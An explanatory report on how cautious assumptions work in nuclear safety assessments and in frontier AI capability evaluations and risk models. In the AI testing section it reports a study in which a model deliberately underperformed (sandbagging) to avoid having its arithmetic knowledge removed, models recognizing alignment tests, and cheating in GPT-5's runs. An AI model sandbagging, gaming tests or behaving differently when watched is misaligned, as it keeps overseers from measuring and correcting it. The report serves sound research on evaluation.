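A cautious limit can also reduce the risk of one accident and increase the risk of another. Appendix K's pessimistic calculations for pipe breaks restricted how much power any part of the core could produce. According to the Federal Register notice, loosening that restriction would give designers more freedom to arrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons hit the wall of the reactor vessel. Neutrons gradually make the steel brittle, and a brittle vessel is more likely to crack if cold water suddenly enters it.

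The British guide *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, from the Nuclear Institute, gives similar advice. It warns that too much conservatism, as well as too little, "can be the enemy of safety", and it requires the analysis as a whole to be conservative, but not every element of it.

### Yucca Mountain

The US government planned to bury most of the country's spent nuclear fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 2000 the Department of Energy published an assessment of the radiation that people nearby might receive over many thousands of years. It simulated rain seeping through the rock, containers corroding, and radioactive material reaching the groundwater. It used realistic ranges for some inputs and deliberately pessimistic values for others.

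The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent federal agency, objected to this mixture of cautious and realistic assumptions and asked the department to quantify the conservatism and uncertainty in its estimates. In January 2002 the board told Congress that the technical basis for those estimates was "weak to moderate". An international peer review published that year, organized by the Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency, was more favorable. It found the assessment good enough to support a statement that the repository would probably meet the standard for 10,000 years. But it also criticized the mixture of assumptions and recommended that the department explain how the repository was likely to behave.

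A mixed estimate is neither an upper bound nor a best estimate, so it is unclear what to compare it with. It can also mislead researchers about which parts of the system matter. If assessors assume that the rock holds back almost nothing, the metal containers seem to provide nearly all the protection, and studying the rock seems pointless. Regulatory Guide 1.174 warns of the same problem in reactor assessments, where analysts often study the main dangers in detail and treat the others more cautiously, which distorts comparisons between them.

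In 2001, the Department of Energy used more realistic inputs in a new analysis of the repository. The highest predicted doses, which were far in the future, fell considerably. But the new analysis also allowed for a few badly made containers, and it predicted very small doses during the first 10,000 years, when the earlier assessment had predicted none under normal conditions. The earlier assessment had therefore been too pessimistic about the distant future and had left out a possible early leak.

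It can be hard to tell which value of an uncertain quantity is the pessimistic one. Suppose a repository leaks into an aquifer that supplies a village, and an assessor isn't sure how wet the future climate will be. A wet climate would bring more water to the waste, but it would also send more water through the aquifer and dilute whatever leaks out. Suppose it triples both flows. Some radioactive substances dissolve only until the water is saturated, so three times as much water carries away three times as much of them, and their concentration in the aquifer stays the same. Others escape only as fast as the solid fuel breaks down, however much water there is, so their concentration falls to a third.

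| | Dry climate | Wet climate |
|---|---|---|
| Water flowing through the aquifer per year | 1 million m³ | 3 million m³ |
| Leak of a substance limited by saturation | 1 g per year | 3 g per year |
| Its concentration in the village's water | 1 µg per m³ | 1 µg per m³ |
| Leak of a substance limited by fuel breakdown | 1 g per year | 1 g per year |
| Its concentration in the village's water | 1 µg per m³ | 0.33 µg per m³ |

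The wet climate doesn't change the village's exposure to the first substance, and it cuts exposure to the second by two thirds. An assessor who chose the wet climate as the cautious assumption would therefore understate the danger. If water also made the containers corrode much sooner, the cautious direction could change again.

The assessor could get a true upper bound by assuming a wet climate around the waste and a dry one in the aquifer. That would give 3 micrograms per cubic meter for the first substance, three times as much as either climate would produce. The bound is useful if that concentration is harmless. Otherwise, the assessor has to go back to a realistic model, because no single climate would produce it.

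### The Fukushima evacuation

The safe direction can also be unclear for protective actions such as evacuation. After an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers to leave, and later evacuated some areas further away. More than 50 hospital patients died during the evacuation or soon afterwards, some of them from cold and dehydration. By the early 2020s, officials in Fukushima Prefecture had attributed more than 2,300 deaths to hardships that followed the disaster, such as interrupted medical care, repeated moves and stress. Not all of those who died had left because of radiation, since the earthquake and tsunami also destroyed many homes.

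In 2012 John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson used the linear no-threshold model to estimate how many cancer deaths radiation from the Fukushima accident would cause. Their best estimate was 130 worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100. They calculated that evacuating the 20-kilometer zone had prevented at most 245 deaths. Officials had by then linked about 600 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, so Ten Hoeve and Jacobson concluded that the evacuation might have caused more deaths than it prevented.

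The comparison is rough because the estimate of lives saved covers only the 20-kilometer zone, while the official counts cover a wider area. Officials also had to decide before they knew how much radiation would escape. Winds carried much of it out to sea, and a larger release or a different wind would have made the evacuation more valuable. But the cautious assumption about radiation did not protect frail patients whom rescuers moved in a hurry.

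Michio Murakami and colleagues examined this trade-off in 2015 for 191 residents and 184 staff of three nursing homes. They expressed each risk as days of life lost, added up over the whole group:

| Scenario | Days of life lost |
|---|---|
| Hurried evacuation in March, as happened | 11,000 |
| Careful evacuation in June | 27 |
| Staying, with a dose of 2,000 mrem each | 1,100 |
| Staying, with a dose of 10,000 mrem each | 5,800 |

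Even a dose of 10,000 mrem, twice the annual US limit for nuclear workers, would have shortened the group's lives by about half as much in total as the hurried evacuation did. The loss from the careful evacuation would have been 400 times smaller than from the hurried one, so most of the harm came from moving residents before anyone had arranged suitable transport, medical care and places for them to stay. For these homes, the safest choice was to shelter residents until they could travel safely, provided that staff, food and medicine could still reach them.

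## AI capability tests as lower bounds, and what it takes to rule a danger out

For reactors and evacuations, it was often unclear which assumption was the safe one. Tests of AI models, by contrast, usually underestimate what the models can do. If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task, but a model that fails might succeed with a better prompt, another tool or a second try. Relying on a raw test score is therefore cautious when arguing that AI has progressed, but not when arguing that a model is safe.

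### Why a failed test proves little

A model that can do a task may still fail it by chance. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, runs each model six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a model fails all six times, its true success rate could still be as high as 39 percent, because a model with that rate fails six times in a row about 5 percent of the time. To rule out a success rate above 1 percent with the same confidence, METR would need 299 failures in a row. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who recognizes a good answer, because a model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50.

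Other failures come from weak elicitation, meaning that testers do too little to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or extra training. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal lowers the score just as inability does, so testers often use a version without that training. In an October 2024 entry in the log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

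People can also improve a model after its developer has tested it. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of doing this without expensive retraining, such as giving a model tools or better prompts. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores more than using five times the training compute would have, and some more than using twenty times the compute.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test and let it find a document warning that a high score would lead its developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Its accuracy was 34 percent, compared with 99 percent when the document encouraged high scores.

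Testers have some ways to check for sandbagging. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model gave METR more confidence in the results. But a model that recognizes a test can behave differently in it. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests, which found that recent models increasingly tell the two kinds apart. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but Anthropic lists as a limitation that they may be more capable than it believes.

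Scores can also be too high. The review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating, and METR has people check suspicious runs before it publishes a result. Even a legitimate pass shows only that the model can do the task in the test, so a score can overstate the danger even when it understates the ability tested. For example, a model that answers every question about laboratory technique may still be little help to someone working in a laboratory.

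### A formula for missed dangers

In most cases the error is an underestimate, and Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of it. They put all dangerous abilities on one scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and assume that no test ever detects an ability that the AI system lacks. Their estimate of the danger is the highest level at which any test detects an ability, so it can't exceed the true level, *y*. If *r*(*u*) is the rate at which tests detect abilities at level *u*, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some lower level *x* is

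*P*(estimate ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrating from *x* to *y*

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between *x* and the truth, and the estimate stays at or below *x* only if every one of them misses. If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the estimate ends up about 1/*k* below the truth on average. A rate of 2 gives a gap of half a level, and a rate of 0.5 gives a gap of two levels. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but they define it as the estimate minus the truth, which makes it negative.)

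Suppose that AI systems become more dangerous by one level per time step, and that a company will act when its tests show that a system has passed level 5. The outcome depends on how sensitive the tests are and whether they stay sensitive at higher levels:

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 2 at every level | Under 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
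| Rate of 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Rate of 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Rate of 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.3 steps |

With the less sensitive tests, the average delay gets shorter when coverage gets worse, because the company now misses many crossings it would have detected late, and the average leaves them out. A company that judged its tests by the crossings they caught would think the tests had improved. If the tests are weak at the threshold itself, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80 percent with either set of tests.

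Bova and colleagues chose these rates only for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. Real dangers also don't fit on a single scale. But the model shows why a company needs sensitive tests both near its threshold and well above it. The model also relies on the assumption that people act on what the tests detect, and Bova and colleagues warn that staff facing a deadline may dismiss early signs of danger as false alarms and then design new tests to justify the dismissal.

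### Corrections and buffers

Developers can correct for underestimates by trying harder to bring out dangerous abilities. Anyone can download and retrain OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, so before releasing them in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained versions to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. These versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" level. This result is much better evidence of safety than the ordinary models' scores, although it depends on the skill of OpenAI's team and the methods available in 2025.

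A company can also respond before a model reaches the dangerous level. To do this, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level.

A third correction allows for progress before the next test. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, with a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase. A sixfold buffer lasts about nine months at the 10.7-fold annual growth that followed Cotra's 2020 forecast, compared with about 17 months at the 3.6-fold rate she expected.

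Anthropic never fully established this buffer. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish it, because its techniques couldn't confidently predict what a larger model could do, and that it had relied on rough predictions. It also lengthened the testing interval to six months because three-month intervals had led to rushed elicitation. At recent rates, effective compute grows about 3.3-fold in six months, which uses up more than half of a sixfold buffer on a logarithmic scale. A single improvement of the kind Davidson studied, equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, would more than use up the rest.

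These corrections don't compound the way EPA's cautious assumptions do, because a raw AI test score starts out too low and the first corrections only bring the estimate closer to the truth. The estimate becomes protective only when the corrections exceed the original underestimate, and developers rarely know how large that was.

### Stricter safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, though it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave the computers that store the model, and classifiers that screen conversations for weapons work.

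Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. This resembles an EPA default assumption, because the company has to treat the model as dangerous until it has evidence otherwise. Anthropic called its decision proactive and said the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. On a plain reading, the policy left it little choice, because if the company didn't know whether the model needed the safeguards, it could hardly have determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

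The decision was easier to justify because the safeguards were narrow. They targeted help with long sequences of weapons work, not single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. They would still block some legitimate requests, but under the *C*/*L* rule, a precaution with small drawbacks is justified even when the probability of harm is low. Anthropic could also remove the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

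OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same with GPT-5 the next month. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, again because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

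A precautionary classification is sensible when the safeguards aren't too burdensome, but readers can't tell from the label alone whether tests have shown that a model has a dangerous ability or have only failed to rule it out. OpenAI explained which it meant. Someone who counts "High" models to measure progress would need to read that explanation, because the label is precautionary and the count would overstate the capabilities OpenAI had demonstrated.

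A company that takes precautions still has to rule out dangers. When Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4, it also had to rule out the need for even stronger ones. That meant determining whether the model had reached the next threshold, where the tests may be less sensitive.

### Ruling out becomes harder in 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But citing the system cards for that model and its predecessor, which are the reports published with new models, Anthropic added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Doing so also required judgments that were "more subjective than we would like".

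Anthropic had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so the decision about the threshold became less important.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its policy with one built around regular Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. It wrote that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. It could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Reports suit this situation better than a yes-or-no answer because they can describe a risk as uncertain, but they also make it harder for outsiders to say when the company has to act.

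The new policy still has thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, accepts that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model is below the next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model.

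The same system card says that the model's effect on the speed of Anthropic's own AI research was "in line with current trends". Under the current policy, the threshold for AI research is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Being in line with current trends doesn't rule this out, because the trend itself may already have sped up.

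In November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same week. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from it that the threshold "has already been crossed". She works at METR but did not work on the assessment and was not writing on METR's behalf. By her account, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. This comes close to meeting the definition, but the year before may not be the fastest period before AI contributed much, which leaves some room for disagreement.

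The exact wording of the threshold also matters. In April Anthropic had clarified that it meant doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. A company could double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled the speed of improvement. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as software, so Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress through better software alone would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally to software progress, labor would have to become four to nine times as productive.

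### The same scores as a measure of progress

People can use METR's best-known measurements, its time horizons, for opposite purposes. To calculate a model's time horizon, METR estimates how long skilled people take on each of its test tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

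At that rate, a test result quickly goes out of date for anyone deciding whether a model is safe. If the trend continues, time horizons will be about three times as long in six months and ten times as long in a year. A time horizon is also an average, not a limit on what a model can do. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

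METR describes errors in both directions. The people it hires know less about each project than an employee would, so they probably take longer, which makes the models' horizons look too long. Its tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, and models do worse on messy tasks. But METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

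The time horizons of the best models are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. By the summer, it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

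Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

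Claude Opus 4.6, the February model, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. A forecaster who wanted to make a modest claim about progress could report 5.3 hours. But if a company had set a safety threshold at 40 hours, a full working week, it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it, even though the best estimate was well below. As Planned Obsolescence noted, the range is so wide partly because few test tasks were left that the model couldn't do. The upper limit therefore gets harder to find as models get stronger, which is also when it matters most for safety decisions.

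To test work that a computer can't grade, METR has added open-ended tasks and had people score some of them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure therefore doesn't cover the judgment researchers need to choose what to work on. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Like other test results, these failures give only a lower bound on what models can do. The models didn't produce a useful evaluation under METR's conditions, but they might be able to under others.

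Critics of fast forecasts worry more about overestimating what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, METR's horizons greatly overstate how much of a researcher's job AI can do. But they may be a better guide to dangers that resemble the tests, such as breaking into a computer, where an attacker finds out immediately whether an attempt worked.

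### Whether published tests support claims of safety

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He concluded that the reports mostly failed to support the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Models often did well on the biology and hacking tests, and the companies usually didn't explain why those results still indicated safety. He also thought that weak elicitation made the scores too low, and that the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to judge by how much.

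The first of these complaints is the most serious. A company that reports a score of 60 percent and concludes that its model is safe needs to say what score would have worried it, and why. Otherwise readers can't tell whether any result would have led to a different conclusion.

Developers have accepted part of the criticism. Anthropic disclosed its gaps in elicitation and now says when a judgment is uncertain. It also points to outside testing, and reported in September that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of AI research. This hasn't satisfied Mowshowitz (2026), who used the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for his discussion of the risk from automated research in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for Anthropic's next model.

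Companies also have reasons to keep some evidence secret, since detailed results about weapons could help attackers and details about training could help competitors. Anthropic gave concern about competitors as its reason for the redactions in METR's November assessment. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and describe in general terms what was missing. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check whether METR chose the right one.

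## Models that estimate the harm from AI step by step

The harm a company should expect from an AI model depends not only on what the model can do, but also on how many people would misuse it, how often they would try, how good their targets' defenses are and how much damage each success would do. Researchers at SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, have tried to estimate these quantities separately, much as Rasmussen's team did for reactor accidents in 1975. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

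### From a scenario to a yearly loss

A risk model of this kind starts from a scenario, which specifies an attacker, a target and a method. In the scenario that the team studied most closely, moderately skilled criminals break into small businesses, steal and encrypt their files, and demand a ransom. The expected damage per year is

*number of criminal groups × attacks per group × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success*

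Suppose 100 groups each attack 50 businesses a year, 4 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is $40 million a year. Now suppose AI increases the number of groups and the attacks per group by 20 percent each, raises the success rate to 6 percent, and increases the damage per success by 10 percent. The expected damage rises to about $95 million, although no single factor rose by more than 50 percent.

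To calculate the chance of success, the team starts with a standard list of 14 aims that hackers pursue during an attack, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another, and picks those that matter in the scenario. It then multiplies the probabilities of achieving each aim, given that the attackers have already achieved the previous one.

For attackers without AI, the team took these values from government agencies, security companies and past cases, then had an expert review them. To test one reviewer, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities he received, and he objected to all three. That suggests he would notice a bad error, though it doesn't show the other nine values were right.

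To estimate what AI adds, the team had to link test scores to real attacks. It used two benchmarks, one with 40 hacking puzzles and one with 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team asked experts how likely a group with full access to an AI would be to complete a given step of an attack if a particular benchmark task were the hardest the AI could solve. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They could revise their answers after discussing them.

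This takes experts a lot of time. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 people the team approached took part. An earlier workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), invited 20 experts to estimate a single step, and seven answered every question. For the other eight cyberattack scenarios, the team therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

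Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. The team wasn't trying to be cautious in either direction, but several of its simplifications lean one way:

| Part of the risk model | What the team assumed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Mostly familiar kinds of attack | Modest |
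| Success without AI | Historical data, reviewed by an expert | Central |
| Access to AI | Attackers can use all of the AI's abilities | Protective |
| Success with AI | Experts' best guesses and ranges | Central |
| Route of attack | Every step must succeed, and no other route exists | Modest |
| Defenses | Targets don't improve them as AI improves | Protective |
| Damage | No separate estimate of rare disasters | Modest |

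Murray and colleagues support both protective assumptions by arguing that determined users can still get around the safeguards on leading AI models and that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. But the result depends on a mix of cautious and realistic assumptions, as it did in the Yucca Mountain assessment, and nobody knows whether the combined errors make it too high or too low.

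### What the nine risk models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI can write personalized emails and collect information about their recipients. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would increase the risk considerably more. The team advises against using the exact figures to make decisions.

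The uncertainty is large and lopsided. In the ransomware scenario, at least three quarters of the human experts' probability lay below their mean increase, so much of the expected damage comes from possibilities they thought fairly unlikely. The high end of their range also extended further as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

The simulated experts gave lower estimates than the human experts. Their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call the simulated experts "more conservative", which here means that their estimates are lower. A company that used the simulated experts' figures to decide whether an AI was safe to release would be using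 the less cautious set. The team checked the simulated experts against human experts in only one scenario, so the results for the other eight may also be too low.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by top government hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. One explanation is that a mediocre AI tool slows down or misleads skilled attackers. The other is a side effect of how the team calculated means. For quantities such as damage, it used this formula:

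*mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6*

Suppose that without AI, an attack most likely costs $10 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $100 million. The mean is $23.5 million. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI, the most likely cost is $12 million, with a range from $8 million to $16 million. The mean falls to $12 million, even though the most likely cost has risen. The team found that the simulated experts often narrowed the range this way. Lewis and colleagues criticized the Reactor Safety Study for similar overconfidence.

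### Which errors multiply

If an assessor chose a cautious value for every step, the increases would multiply. For example, raising the probability of each of five steps from 50 to 70 percent raises the attack's chance of success from 3 to 17 percent. The SaferAI team avoids this by drawing values from each step's full range instead of always using the high end.

Small assumptions that lower the risk estimate also compound. To save the experts' time, the team didn't ask how AI would change any step that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. This matters little for a single step, because AI could raise its probability of success by at most 18 percent. But if three steps start at 85 percent and AI makes all of them certain, the attack becomes 63 percent more likely to succeed, and the risk model would leave out the whole increase.

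Caution compounds less when errors are correlated, as errors about an AI's ability usually are. If a benchmark makes an AI look better at hacking than it is, experts will probably overestimate how much it helps attackers break in, gain control of a computer and move through the network. When steps fully share an error, the extra steps add no extra caution. The number of criminal gangs and the size of ransoms depend partly on other things, such as policing and insurance, so cautious values for those do compound with a cautious view of the AI.

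Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run of the simulation from the same expert, to keep related errors together. Suppose one expert gives each of an attack's four steps an 80 percent chance of success, and another gives each step 40 percent. The attack succeeds 41 percent of the time with the first expert's values and 2.6 percent with the second's, for an average of 22 percent. If each step's value came from an expert chosen at random, the average would be only 13 percent, because a run would rarely combine four high values.

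This solves only part of the problem. If all the experts misjudge what a benchmark score means, the simulation can't detect it. The team also acknowledges that the simulation doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. Leaving out that link lowers the estimate, while assuming that victims never improve their defenses raises it.

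### The rate without AI

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI model adds to a stated baseline, such as what people could do without it. To calculate it, an assessor needs to know how often attackers would succeed unaided. The way the assessor estimates success with AI determines whether the protective assumption is a low unaided rate or a high one.

Suppose a trial shows that attackers with AI succeed 2 percent of the time. If they would have succeeded 1 percent of the time without it, the AI adds 1 percentage point. If the unaided rate is only 0.2 percent, the AI adds 1.8 points, so the lower rate is the protective assumption. Suppose instead the evidence shows that AI doubles the chance of success, whatever it was before. The AI then adds 1 point if the unaided rate is 1 percent but only 0.2 points if it is 0.2 percent, so the higher rate is the protective assumption.

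| What the assessor knows about success with AI | Added risk if the unaided rate is 1% | Added risk if the unaided rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers succeed 2% of the time | 1 point | 1.8 points |
| AI doubles their chance of success | 1 point | 0.2 points |

An assessor who always rounds the unaided rate down "to be conservative" would therefore overstate the danger in one case and understate it in the other. The SaferAI estimates fall between the two. Its experts estimated the chance of success with AI directly, as in the first row, but only after seeing the unaided rate, and many people would start from that rate and adjust it, as in the second row. One expert seems to have ignored it and gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the unaided rate. The conservative direction may therefore differ between experts in the same study.

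Companies also disagree about what the baseline should be. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found that some developers compare their models with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. They warn that a moving baseline can lead to a "boiling frog" situation, in which the total risk grows unnoticed. If each new model is 10 percent riskier than the last, each increase looks small, but the tenth model is 2.6 times as risky as the one before the first.

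The SaferAI team compares every AI with a world in which attackers get no meaningful help from AI, which prevents this drift. But the team's data came mostly from the previous two or three years, and each year it will be harder to say what criminals would have done without AI. This fixed baseline also measures how much AI as a whole has changed the risk. A company that wants to estimate what one more release would add when similar models are already available needs a moving baseline instead.

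### When the AI is also the safeguard

If the danger is that an AI model will help attackers, the protective assumption is that the model is highly capable. But when a company relies on the model to catch attackers, for example by screening conversations for signs of hacking, it is more protective to assume that the model isn't very capable. A monitor that catches 60 percent of attacks misses four times as many as one that catches 90 percent.

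The two assumptions conflict if the same model both helps attackers and monitors for attacks. Suppose a weaker version would help 10 out of every 1,000 attempted attacks succeed but, as a monitor, would stop half of those, leaving 5. A stronger version would help 40 succeed but stop 90 percent of them, leaving 4.

| Assumed ability | Successes without monitoring | Share stopped | Remaining successes |
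|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| High | 40 | 90% | 4 |
| High as helper, low as monitor | 40 | 50% | 20 |

In this invented case, the weaker model is slightly more dangerous overall. The last row gives a protective bound, but it combines a strong helper with a weak monitor, just as the bound for the leaking repository combined a wet climate with a dry one. Some models may have both traits, since helping and monitoring take different skills. A company that has tested its model at both jobs can use the results instead of assuming the worst about each. The SaferAI risk models leave out safeguards, although the team suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past them.

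### Trials of AI help for novices in biology

Researchers could replace experts' guesses about how much an AI helps with measurements, by giving the AI to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

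In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that modeled parts of a longer biological procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Five people without AI did so (6.6 percent), as did four people with AI (5.2 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

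So few people finished that this result is weak evidence. Experts and forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the true effect was positive. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

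A modest claim about AI would be that the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. A best estimate would be an increase of about 40 percent on a typical task. A protective estimate would come from the upper part of the interval. If underestimating the effect is nine times as bad as overestimating it, the quantile rule gives the 90th percentile, which is roughly a doubling if the uncertainty is lognormal. The same trial supports all three statements, so a company that cites it as evidence of safety needs to say which one it is relying on.

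The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make the average novice five times as successful at a typical task, but it can't rule out that they doubled the success rate. Whether it rules out a dangerous amount of help depends on how large an increase would be dangerous. Anthropic's weapons threshold refers to models that "significantly" help people with basic technical training, and it is unclear from that word whether a doubling would count.

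The trial's design is also protective in some ways but not others. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, which made the trial less likely to understate the risk. But participants received only four hours of training in using AI, 40 percent of the AI group never showed the AI a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. More skilled users might have gained more, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

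The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials. Someone working alone would presumably succeed less often, and the estimated increase from AI depends on that unaided rate. Multiplying 6.6 percent by 1.42 adds 2.8 percentage points, but if the real unaided rate is 0.1 percent, the same ratio adds only 0.04 points. An assessor who uses the smaller figure assumes that AI helps no more with the parts of the work the trial left out than with the parts it included.

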